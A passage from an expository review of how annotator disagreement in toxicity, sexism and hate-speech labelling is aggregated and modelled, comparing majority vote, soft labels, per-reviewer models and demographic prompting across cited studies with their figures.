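| Toxic only if most of each group flag it | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Safe only if most of each group clear it | Toxic | Toxic |
| Community Notes formula | Not toxic (0.24, needs 0.40) | Not toxic (0.24) |

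Changing the mix of reviewers has a clear effect only on majority vote and the soft label, the two most common ways to turn judgments into training labels. Under the group-based rules, the people who define the groups and set the default have the influence that the recruiter has under those two methods. Under Dawid–Skene, the label depends on the reviewers' records on other comments. If most of those comments are unrelated to the targeted group, members and outsiders will get similar scores, and the model will produce the same label as a majority vote.

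## Which rules for combining judgments produce better classifiers?

Researchers can compare rules by training a classifier on each rule's labels and seeing which does best on a test. The test labels also depend on a rule for combining judgments, and the choice of that rule can change which classifier scores highest.

A classifier trained on majority votes would score the comment that four of ten reviewers flagged near 0, one trained on soft labels near 0.4, and one trained only on the targeted group's labels near 0.75. If any score above 0.5 counts as a flag, only the first two classifiers are right on a test set labelled by majority vote, and only the third is right on a test set labelled by members of the targeted group. If the test instead measures how close each score comes to the share of all ten reviewers who flagged the comment, the soft-label classifier is the most accurate.

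*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained the same language model separately on the majority votes and on the full split of answers.

| Measure | Correct answer | Trained on majority votes | Trained on soft labels |
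|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | Majority vote | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Majority vote | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | Split among 100 people | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Correlation of the model's uncertainty with people's disagreement (higher is better) | Split among 100 people | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The difference in accuracy is not significant. Calibration error measures whether answers that a model gives with, for example, 62% confidence are right 62% of the time. When 62% of people choose an answer, majority vote counts it as correct, so a model that reports 62% confidence is scored as underconfident. Majority-vote training therefore does better on this measure. KL divergence is the sum of h × log(h/p) over the possible answers, where h is the share of people who chose an answer and p is the model's probability for it. It is zero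 when h and p match for every answer.

Soft-label training minimises KL divergence directly, so its better result on that measure is unsurprising. The correlation is better evidence, because no model was trained to maximise it. Kohli's conclusions also held when the test judgments came from 20 people whose answers had not been used to train any model.

Soft labels make a model less confident, but they also show it which items divide people. A developer can lower the model's confidence without soft labels by mixing every majority label with an even spread over the answers, but this doesn't show the model where people disagree. Kohli tried five strengths of this mixture, and none raised the correlation above 0.49. The strongest came closer to people's answers than soft labels did on the most ambiguous third of items (a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167), but it was much worse on the clearest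 third (0.265 against 0.121).

### How many people would agree with the decision?

When reviewers disagree about a comment, a site must still either remove it or leave it up. A classifier could predict exactly how reviewers split and still make decisions that many users reject. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, therefore measured how many individual reviewers would agree with each decision.

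Counting every disagreement would be too harsh, since some reviewers would contradict themselves if asked again. Gordon and colleagues instead estimated each reviewer's primary label, the answer that person would give most often over many repetitions. If a reviewer departs from it with probability p each time, two of that reviewer's answers to the same question differ at the rate

r = 2p(1 − p)

which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. Jigsaw's public dataset of 1.8 million comments contains about 100,000 repeat judgments, so the researchers could measure r directly. For comments that 55% to 60% of reviewers flagged, r was 0.291, so p is about 0.18. The share of reviewers whose primary label is "toxic" is then

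(observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six flags out of ten, this comes to about 65%. A classifier that flags the comment agrees with 65% of people, and no classifier can do better on it.

Gordon and colleagues then tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. Its AUC would be 1 on an ordinary test set, but it was 0.73 against individual primary labels. The best published model scored 0.95 on the ordinary test, so their summary of the result as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers. One real model that they scored both ways fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

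Most of the oracle's drop comes from judgments it misses. It caught only 49% of individual "toxic" judgments, so by this estimate about half of them concerned comments that most reviewers had judged non-toxic. A classifier that reproduced majority votes perfectly would miss that half.

The 0.73 is uncertain, because a second way of estimating p, which uses patterns across reviewers instead of repeat judgments, gives 0.81. The oracle also answers only yes or no, whereas AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments. A classifier that scored comments by the share of people who object would rank a comment with four flags above one with none, and its AUC would be higher than the oracle's. So 0.73 is a limit only for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. And when the researchers checked their correction on 577 comments that some reviewers had judged at least three times, it brought the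 AUC only 36% closer to the value based on those reviewers' most frequent answers.

The same oracle agreed with 63% of primary labels on the credibility of news articles and 80% on adult content, but with 91% on what a photograph shows and 99.7% on which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Where nearly everyone agrees, most rules produce the same labels. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that even seemingly objective tasks contain disagreement that tests should reflect, though these figures suggest doing so will often change little.

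Gordon and colleagues' measure also weights all reviewers equally. If a targeted group makes up a tenth of the reviewers, a classifier could disagree with every member of that group on a comment and still agree with 90% of reviewers.

### Five rules and seven language models

The widest direct comparison of rules for combining judgments concerns chatbots rather than classifiers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five qualities. For toxicity, for example, they rated their agreement that the answer was toxic, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Many of the answers were offensive because an uncensored model had written them. Each of the 1,761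 answers got about three ratings per quality.

The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each set of labels to train seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce answers that raters preferred and less likely to produce those they rejected. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the new outputs from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average change in this score from before DPO training. The middle column is derived from the number of answers and ratings and the rate of disagreement.

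| Rule | Labels it leaves | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal about safety.

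The amount of data could explain part of this. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the full-consensus rule discarded most of the dataset. Its poor result may be largely due to training on only 260 examples rather than to requiring consensus. The comparison between averaging and majority vote is more informative because both leave one label per answer. Even so, averaging did almost as well as keeping every rater's label.

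Majority vote was at a disadvantage here because three raters choosing among five possible ratings often produce no majority. If the ratings are 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, but majority vote means picking one of the three at random. That probably explains why it barely beat using a single rater's answer. The result is a good reason not to take the most common of three ratings on a five-point scale. It is weaker evidence against majority vote on whether a comment is toxic, because three reviewers always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question.

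A model can also produce less toxic output without following its raters more closely. If raters found some blunt answers acceptable, a model that stopped producing them would score better in this study but follow the raters less closely. Nobody asked the raters, or anyone like them, to judge the new outputs. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time, which gives some confidence in large differences but not in small ones.

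### Rules compared with composition

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on women's and men's ratings, using equal numbers of each and keeping every rating. The models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's by 0.035. The difference in toxicity between keeping every rating and using majority vote was more than twice as large, at 0.084.

Reducing the five-point scale to yes or no made the fall in toxicity 0.044 smaller. In models trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, replacing DPO with another training method, GRPO, shrank the fall from 0.159 to 0.020.

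The size of each effect depends on how different the options are, so this result doesn't show that rules generally matter more than reviewers. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's, a modest gap, and agreement within each group was low (alpha = 0.38 for both). Groups with sharply different standards could produce a larger effect. The effect of rules could also be smaller if the rules were similar, as with averaging and keeping every rating, which differed by just 0.013.

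The seven models also learned from the same 1,095 raters. Consistent results across models show that the effects don't depend on one model's design, but not that a different group of raters would produce the same effects. The comparison does support the conclusion that a project that recruits raters carefully and then takes the most common of three ratings may lose more than it gained from the recruiting.

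### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested how the combining rule affects classifiers with the amount of text held constant. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The researchers then trained two Arabic language models on majority votes, on soft labels, and on each reviewer's separate answers.

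They measured agreement with the majority by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two categories. They measured closeness to the reviewers' split by 2 × |s − ŝ|, where s is the share who called the comment sexist and ŝ is the predicted share. This distance runs from 0 to 2, and giving every comment the same best-guess share scores about 0.74. These are averages over both models and the three dialects:

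| Training labels | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.751 | 0.508 |
| Soft labels | 0.751 | 0.486 |
| Each reviewer's answers | 0.755 | 0.470 |

None of the 16 comparisons with majority-vote training showed a clear difference in macro-F1, and only five showed a clear difference in distance from the reviewers' judgments. The changes were larger when contested and unanimous comments were considered separately. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the reviewers' judgments on contested comments in seven of eight tests, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight.

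A general loss of confidence would produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier lowers its score from 1 to 0.8. On a comment that two of three reviewers called sexist, the distance falls from 0.67 to 0.27. On a comment that all three called sexist, it rises from 0 to 0.4. To improve on both kinds, the classifier would have to identify which comments are contested, and none of these classifiers did so reliably. At best, they ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple word-counting model.

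Kohli's models, in contrast, did learn something about which items divide people. This may be because they trained on 100 judgments per item, while Bazaid and Zubiaga's trained on three, although the tasks also differ. If 20% of people would call a comment sexist, three reviewers will be unanimous about it 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and the classifier's training data will then show no disagreement.

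A single score can also hide which mistakes a classifier makes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model prompted without training on these labels, reached a macro-F1 of 0.799 on the combined test set. The better of the two trained models reached 0.771 with majority-vote labels. But 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, compared with 42% to 58% for the trained models. It often flagged religious advice about modest dress, including comments that all three reviewers had cleared, while the trained models more often missed implicit sexism. A site that compared only macro-F1 scores would miss this tradeoff between wrongful removals and missed abuse.

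Research on other tasks is broadly consistent with the combining rule having a small effect on a classifier's agreement with the majority. *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, which studies borderline abusive tweets, reports that majority vote is a strong baseline but still recommends soft labels over hard ones. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, found that hard labels may give the highest F1 scores on emotions in text, while soft labels give predictions that better reflect how much people differ. However, their hard label came from an any-flag rule, not a majority vote.

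### When there is a fact to find

In medical images, by contrast, a reviewer can miss something that is there. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) examines photographs of the retina that doctors grade for damage caused by diabetes. Retinal specialists set the reference grades, discussing any images they disagreed on until they reached agreement. Measured against those grades, a majority vote of ophthalmologists missed about 16% of the cases with moderate or worse disease. The most common error was overlooking a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

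The researchers then used a small set of these adjudicated grades to tune their classifier, and its AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986. They switched to higher-resolution images at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to adjudication alone.

The test is circular in the same way as a majority-vote test set, because the specialists' agreed grades were used as the correct answers. This is less worrying here because one doctor can point to a microaneurysm and the others can then see it. When reviewers argue about whether a joke is sexist, the one who gives way may have noticed something new or may just be tired of arguing.

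### More items, or more reviewers per item?

Every rule that combines judgments needs several of them per item, and each extra judgment of one comment is a judgment the project can't spend on another. Suppose it can pay for B judgments and uses m reviewers per item, which gives B/m items. Let V₁ be the variance between items in the share of people who would flag them, and V₂ the variance between judgments of the same item. If the project wants to estimate an average, such as how often people agree with a classifier, the variance of its estimate is

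(V₁ + V₂/m) ÷ (B/m) = (m × V₁ + V₂) ÷ B

This grows with m, so one judgment on each of many items gives the most precise average. The same logic can apply to choosing between classifiers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's finding that, under particular assumptions about the comparison, labelling more items is better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough.

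The answer changes if the items themselves are expensive. If obtaining one costs as much as c judgments, the best number of reviewers is

m = √(c × V₂/V₁)

Krippendorff's alpha is roughly the share of total variance that lies between items, so V₂/V₁ is about (1 − α)/α. For a scan that costs as much as ten judgments, the formula gives three or four reviewers if alpha is 0.45 and six if it is 0.2. It gives one reviewer for comments that cost almost nothing to collect.

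Training is different from estimating an average, but the arithmetic often points the same way. Suppose a question has a right answer and each reviewer finds it 70% of the time, with independent errors. By a standard approximation, n labels with accuracy a teach a classifier about as much as n × (2a − 1)² labels without errors. A budget of 10,000 judgments then buys:

| Reviewers per item | Items | Correct labels after a majority vote | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
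|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 70% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 78% | 1,080 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 84% | 910 |

The approximation assumes that errors are random and that the classifier can average over them. Svensson and colleagues found, in work with tumour cells, that some classifiers cannot. Extra reviewers are also the only option once a project has labelled every item it can get.

Single judgments have another advantage when people hold different standards. If 20% of the pool would flag each of a set of similar comments, single judgments label 20% of the comments toxic, while a majority vote labels 10% toxic with three reviewers per comment and 6% with five. Single judgments preserve the minority's share in the dataset, and a classifier can recover that share by averaging over similar comments.

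A small group of reviewers can't show whether a particular comment is contested. If 40% of people would flag a comment, the share of three reviewers who flag it typically differs from that figure by 28 percentage points. The gap is 15 points with ten reviewers and 7 with 50. Kohli measured how this affects training by drawing smaller groups from the 100 reviewers. About ten reviewers per item captured 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence that soft labels brought. Predictions of which items people disagree about kept improving until there were 20 to 50 reviewers per item. But Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so 50 reviewers cost five times as much as ten, and the experiment doesn't show whether spending the extra money on labeling new items would have been better.

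In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used three datasets of emotions in conversation to measure how much each extra label from other reviewers helps predict one reviewer's label for the same item. In the first dataset, seeing one other label multiplied the probability assigned to the reviewer's actual label by about 1.8 (geometric mean), and seeing a second multiplied it by a further 1.25. Across the three datasets, the second label improved the prediction by 32% to 38% as much as the first, measured on a logarithmic scale.

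*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more reviewers to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to those with strong consensus. This works only if the project can predict which items those are. When Wen and colleagues chose which items received extra judgments, their methods clearly did better than spreading the judgments evenly on two datasets but gave no improvement on the third.

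Jigsaw used the adaptive approach, collecting more judgments on the comments with the most uncertain labels. A project that does this may stop collecting judgments too early on comments that offend a minority. If 20% of the pool would flag a comment, the first three reviewers will all clear it 51% of the time, and it will then seem to need no further review. Choosing some comments for extra review at random, or because they mention a particular group, would catch some of the ones missed.

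These results favour different designs for training and test sets. With 20,000 judgments, a project could collect one judgment on each of 15,000 training comments and 25 on each of 200 test comments. The estimated share of people who object to a divisive test comment would then typically be off by about ten percentage points. The project could collect the test judgments and use Gordon and colleagues' method to estimate how many people a perfect yes-or-no classifier would satisfy before paying for the training judgments. But if only a tenth of the test reviewers belong to a targeted group, each comment will have two or three judgments from that group, too few to show what its members think of it. A project that cares about their view would need to recruit more of them for the test set, even if it leaves the training pool unchanged.

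## Can a model predict how each reviewer would judge a new item?

When a comment has only two or three judgments from a targeted group, a developer can recruit more members of that group or try to predict what members who never saw the comment would have said. Nearly all the possible judgments in a large dataset are missing. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, where each person rated only 20 comments, the share is more than 99.9%. New comments have no judgments at all. To learn how a panel of six members of the targeted group and four outsiders would judge them, a developer has to ask ten people about each comment or predict their answers.

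Predicting each reviewer's judgments can also remove some noise from training. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different reviewers. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, majority vote labels one post hateful and the other harmless. Those labels give a classifier contradictory evidence about the phrase. A model that also receives each reviewer's identity can attribute the difference to the reviewers.

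### One output per reviewer

Davani and colleagues' main design has two parts. An encoder (here BERT, a pretrained language model) turns post i into a list of 768 numbers, h_i. Each reviewer j then has a separate output layer, called a head, with its own weights w_j and constant b_j. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to

P(reviewer j flags post i) = σ(w_j · h_i + b_j)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Training minimises

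loss = − sum of log P(the answer reviewer j gave to post i)

over the judgments that exist, and ignores the missing ones. Because all the heads share one encoder, every judgment helps the model read text, whoever made it.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 reviewers had labelled for hate speech. Each reviewer labelled about 4,800 posts on average.

| Model | F1 against the majority vote | F1 against each reviewer's own labels |
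|---|---|---|
| One classifier trained on majority votes | 57.3 | Not measured |
| A separate classifier for each reviewer | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Shared encoder, one head per reviewer | 59.5 | 63.2 |

Predicting each reviewer's judgment and then taking a majority vote worked slightly better than taking the vote before training. Without a result for the empty cell, we can't tell how much of the 63.2 comes from distinguishing between reviewers and how much comes from the text of the post alone.

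The heads did less well on Reddit posts that 82 people had labelled for emotions, beating the majority-vote classifier on two of six emotions, with overlapping scores. Twenty-nine of those people had each contributed fewer than 1,000 training labels, and reviewers marked "fear" on only 1.6% of posts, so some heads had no positive example to learn from. When Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 people, the heads beat the majority-vote classifier on four emotions, again with overlapping scores. Dropping people with few labels won't suit a developer who wants to preserve unusual views, and few crowdworkers ever label 1,000 items.

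The spread of the heads' answers also tracked human disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. But on the Gab posts, a model trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well. A developer therefore needs individual predictions to find out who will disagree about a post, but not to estimate how much people will disagree.

### Reviewer embeddings

A head for a yes-or-no question has 769 numbers to learn, far more than 20 labels can determine. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, proposed a design called AART for reviewers like these. It gives each reviewer an embedding, a learned list of numbers f_j, adds this to the text's own list e(x_i), and passes the sum to one classifier that everyone shares:

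g(x_i, j) = e(x_i) + f_j

The training loss has three parts:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of the lengths of all f_j) + α × contrastive loss

The second part penalises long embeddings, which keeps each reviewer's embedding near zero unless moving it helps predict their labels. At zero, the model treats all reviewers alike. The contrastive part pulls two reviewers' embeddings together when they give the same text the same label and pushes them apart when they give it different labels. The settings λ and α control how much each part counts.

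A simple sum limits what the model can learn. If the shared classifier is a single linear layer with weights w and constant b, then

log odds that reviewer j flags text i = w · e(x_i) + b + w · f_j

and the last term is the same for every text. The embedding then makes a reviewer stricter or more lenient across the board. Suppose the average reviewer flags the insult in the ten-reviewer example 40% of the time. A shift of 1.5 raises that to 75%, the rate among the targeted group's members, but it also raises the chance of flagging a bland comment from 5% to 19%. To represent someone who is strict about insults to one group and relaxed about everything else, a model needs a head, or a classifier that combines text and reviewer in a more complicated way.

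Knowing how strict a reviewer is still helps a lot in predicting their judgments when labels are scarce. In one test dataset, 819 people labelled 9,814 tweets for offensiveness. They gave 60 labels each on average, though a few gave many more.

| Model | F1, averaged over reviewers | F1, over all judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 66.8 | 72.0 |
| One head per reviewer | 61.9 | 74.2 |
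| AART | 69.7 | 77.4 |

The heads beat the majority-vote classifier when every judgment counts equally but lose to it when every reviewer counts equally, because they predict prolific reviewers well and occasional ones badly. They were 14 percentage points less accurate for the quarter of reviewers with the fewest labels than for the rest, compared with a gap of 6 points for AART. On an irony dataset, where 74 people had each given roughly 190 labels, AART's lead over the other models shrank to about a point when averaged over reviewers, and the heads were slightly ahead when averaged over all judgments.

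Even perfect knowledge of a reviewer wouldn't give perfect predictions, because reviewers don't always judge the same item the same way. Abercrombie and colleagues retested reviewers on offensive language. Gordon and colleagues' formula for primary labels implies that those reviewers depart from their usual answers about 15% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right about 85% of the time on those comments.

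### Partial pooling

Suppose a new reviewer has judged four comments and flagged three, while the pool as a whole flags 30% of similar comments. Going by the reviewer's own labels alone gives an expected flagging rate of 75%, which trusts four answers too much. Going by the pool gives 30%, which ignores them. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

estimate = (n × own rate + k × pool's rate) ÷ (n + k)

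Here n is the number of labels from the reviewer, and k says how many labels' worth of evidence the pool provides. A common statistical model sets k from how much reviewers really differ. If m is the pool's rate and s is the typical spread of individual reviewers' true rates around it, then

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

With a rate of 0.3 and a spread of about 14 percentage points, k is 10. If the reviewer keeps flagging three out of every four comments, the estimate changes as follows.

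| Labels from the reviewer | Own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30% |
| 4 | 75% | 43% |
| 40 | 75% | 66% |
| 400 | 75% | 74% |

If reviewers differed by only 5 points, k would be 83 and the first four labels would move the estimate only to 32%. AART's penalty on long embeddings and the Community Notes penalty that holds back notes with few ratings have a similar effect. Xu and Jurgens, who reviewed more than 110 papers, conclude that the most successful models of disagreement use some form of partial pooling.

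Pooling disadvantages people with unusual standards. If a member of a small group has given only four labels, their prediction mostly reflects other people's opinions. The developer could instead pull the estimate towards the average of the reviewer's own group. In the ten-reviewer example, a newcomer from the targeted group would then start at 75% rather than the pool's 40%. This helps only if members of a group judge items similarly enough.

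### Does it help to know the reviewer's demographics?

Assuming that people in the same demographic group judge alike risks the ecological fallacy, inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested the assumption on 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' survey. They started with a model that had one head per reviewer. Between the encoder and the heads, they added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender. They did the same for age, education and sexual orientation, one trait at a time. As a control, they shuffled people randomly among the groups, which keeps the extra layer but removes its link to the trait.

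The real groups never did significantly better than the shuffled groups or the plain heads. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 with the plain heads, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order.

Each reviewer had only about 17 training labels, so a useful group average should have been able to help a lot. But every prediction also depended on a head trained on those 17 labels, which could have hidden a small improvement. The experiment tested whether demographics add anything to a person's own labels, so they might still help predict the judgments of someone who hasn't given any.

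*Beyond Demographics* also tested that case by fine-tuning Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 147,297 judgments from 2,614 Americans across five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. Before each text, the researchers added a description of the reviewer (such as "a woman, 40 to 44 years old"), an arbitrary identity number, or both. They trained each version 30 times so they could detect small differences.

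When reviewers from the training data judged new texts, giving the model their demographics improved its predictions. Giving it each reviewer's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers brought no further improvement. Neither helped with reviewers who were not in the training data. That was inevitable for ID numbers, which carry no information about a new reviewer, but age, gender, race and education could have helped.

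Demographic details seem to improve predictions because a detailed profile can identify an individual reviewer. If only one reviewer is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, the model can learn his habits without learning anything about Asian men in general. The improvement came mostly from reviewers with unique profiles, and predictions did not consistently improve for those who shared a profile with many others.

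### A study that found a benefit

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, disagree, arguing that single traits are too coarse and that a separate head for each reviewer can't learn from so few labels. Instead of heads, their model converts each reviewer's whole profile into an embedding and uses a contrastive loss to bring together the profiles of people who label alike. Its F1 score was 0.725 on a hate speech dataset and 0.645 on part of Kumar and colleagues' data, compared with 0.415 and 0.486 for a text-only classifier and 0.608 and 0.543 for one with heads.

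Much of that gain depends on which text encoder the researchers used. The scores above come from Sentence-BERT, the encoder they judged best overall. With two others, the text-only classifier did far better:

| Encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with profiles | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
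| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, classifiers that use reviewer profiles score about 0.01 higher than the text-only classifier on hate speech, which is less than the variation between training runs, and 0.03 to 0.04 higher on toxicity. Some of the gain may come from the training labels rather than the profiles, because the text-only classifier learned from majority votes while the others learned from individual labels.

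The name-tag problem applies here too. In the hate speech data, six age bands, eight levels of education, three genders, and yes-or-no codes for being white and being straight allow 576 combinations. Politics and income multiply that number further, but the data include only 2,316 people. Zhang and Çöltekin didn't compare profiles with plain identity embeddings, so we can't tell whether their model learned about groups or recognised individuals.

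They also report that education and politics shape the learned embeddings most, and race and sexuality least. They measured how often a reviewer's 50 nearest neighbours share the reviewer's trait, divided by how often two random reviewers share it. The maximum possible ratio depends on the trait. In the hate speech data, two random reviewers match on sexuality 78% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed 1.29, and it was 1.16. For education, the maximum is about 4.1, and the ratio was 2.59. The ranking therefore partly reflects how many categories each trait has.

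The studies differ in what was new to the model when the researchers tested it.

| Test | New texts? | New reviewers? | Did demographics help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Yes | No | No, beyond each person's own labels |
| *Beyond Demographics*, first test | Yes | No | Yes, but less than identity numbers |
| *Beyond Demographics*, second test | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Zhang and Çöltekin, hate speech | Yes | Almost none | Hardly, with two of three encoders |
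| Zhang and Çöltekin, toxicity | Yes | About a third | Somewhat |

The "about a third" is calculated from the number of reviewers in the training set, the test set and the whole dataset. The paper doesn't give separate scores for those new reviewers, which would be the most useful evidence in the table. A developer who assembles panels from existing reviewers can rely on tests with familiar reviewers and new texts, but one who wants to predict what a site's users think needs tests where both the reviewers and the texts are new.

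The evidence so far favours those who doubt that demographics help predict a reviewer's judgments, though *Beyond Demographics* cites one study in which demographics improved predictions and identity codes did worse than text alone. Nobody has found that demographics add much once a model has a reasonable number of a reviewer's own labels. Attitudes may add more. According to the same paper, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on information about their reviewers and found that attitudes towards sexism mattered more than demographics, but they had only 600 training examples. Measuring attitudes also requires a questionnaire, and the time might be better spent collecting 20 more labels from the same person.

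### Grouping reviewers who agree

If demographic groups are too loose, a developer can form groups from the labels themselves. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, compare every pair of reviewers on the items both have judged and turn their agreement (Cohen's kappa) into a distance:

distance = 1 − agreement

A clustering algorithm then sorts the reviewers into groups, usually three. The majority judgment in each group becomes that group's label, and the model has one output per group instead of one per reviewer. Reviewers don't have to disclose their race or politics, and those who label only a few items share an output with others who label similarly.

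The paper covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, but only 15 datasets had enough reviewers to cluster. On 11 of those 15, a shared encoder with one output per cluster of reviewers outperformed one with an output per reviewer. In Nigerian Pidgin, where one reviewer had labelled 7,982 posts and another 676, F1 rose from 25 to 63.

The comparison with majority vote is less reliable. On the Nigerian Pidgin posts, the majority-vote classifier scored 23.5, while a classifier that called every post "negative", the most common label, would score about 23.7. On the Mozambican Portuguese posts, the majority-vote classifier scored 26.5, exactly the score it would get by always choosing the most common label. Training probably failed both times, so outscoring these classifiers shows little about how to combine labels.

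Belay and colleagues also took a vote among the clusters and scored it against the original majority vote. This score is useful to a developer who wants one label per item, but it doesn't measure whether the clusters preserved minority views, since a model that erased every minority view could get a perfect score. To test this, one would hold out some of each reviewer's labels and check whether the prediction for that reviewer's cluster matches them better than the overall majority does.

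### Inferring the policy a reviewer applies

Heads and embeddings can predict that someone will flag a comment but not explain why. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, mostly researchers at Apple, fit a model to each reviewer that people can read. They first use language models to build a list of concepts that bear on safety, such as "ammunition", and to mark which ones each text contains. One version of the reviewer's model is then

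log odds of "unsafe" = b + sum of the weights of the concepts present

with no weight below zero. Every text therefore starts out as safe, and concepts can only count against it. Another version consists of rules such as "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is".

The team validated the method on language models' labels. In one test, they instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe, then to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models correctly differed on those two subjects. Across five language models and two datasets, the fitted models matched 71% to 83% of the labels. The rule-based version caught only 47% to 78% of the texts the language models had labeled unsafe.

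For human reviewers, the team used the DICES conversations and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to Google's expert labels. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. An embedding would represent all of these people as strict, but the first group needs clearer instructions, while the other two have found a gap in the policy. Someone has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough.

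Oesterling and colleagues analysed all 123 reviewers, including the 19 whom the DICES team dropped for careless work, so some of the inferred policies may describe people who clicked at random. Their findings about differences between demographic groups are weaker still. One rule combines four concepts to separate reviewers with college degrees from those with a high school education or less, and it picks out a single conversation, in which a chatbot suggests tea for a cough. With 350 conversations and a long list of concepts, a rule like this will nearly always exist.

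### Language models that answer as somebody else

All these methods need labels from real reviewers. Some researchers instead tell a language model to answer as, for example, a Black woman. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this by comparing ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness from 23 open models (4 to 70 billion parameters) with 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

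They compared the whole spread of ratings on the five-point scale and not just the averages. If P_k is the share of the model's probability at or below point k, and Q_k is the share of the group's ratings there, then

similarity = 1 − (|P_1 − Q_1| + |P_2 − Q_2| + |P_3 − Q_3| + |P_4 − Q_4|) ÷ 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match. The important result is how much the score changes when the researchers add the demographic instruction.

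When they weren't told to answer as a member of any group, models trained to follow instructions (the kind most people use) matched White reviewers better than Black or Asian ones, and college graduates better than people with less education. Telling the models to answer as a member of a group made almost no difference on average, because improvements in some cases offset declines in others. For offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to real Black reviewers by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the model's probability one point further from their ratings. The drop was 0.087 for Black women, and 0.035 each for women and for Asian people. For politeness, similarity did not fall for any minority group.

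When told to answer as a Black person or as a woman, the models seem to have applied a stereotype that such people are easily offended. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black reviewers rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average reviewer did, while telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were within 0.003 of the average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian reviewers rated politeness lower than average, but telling the models to answer as an Asian person raised their politeness ratings.

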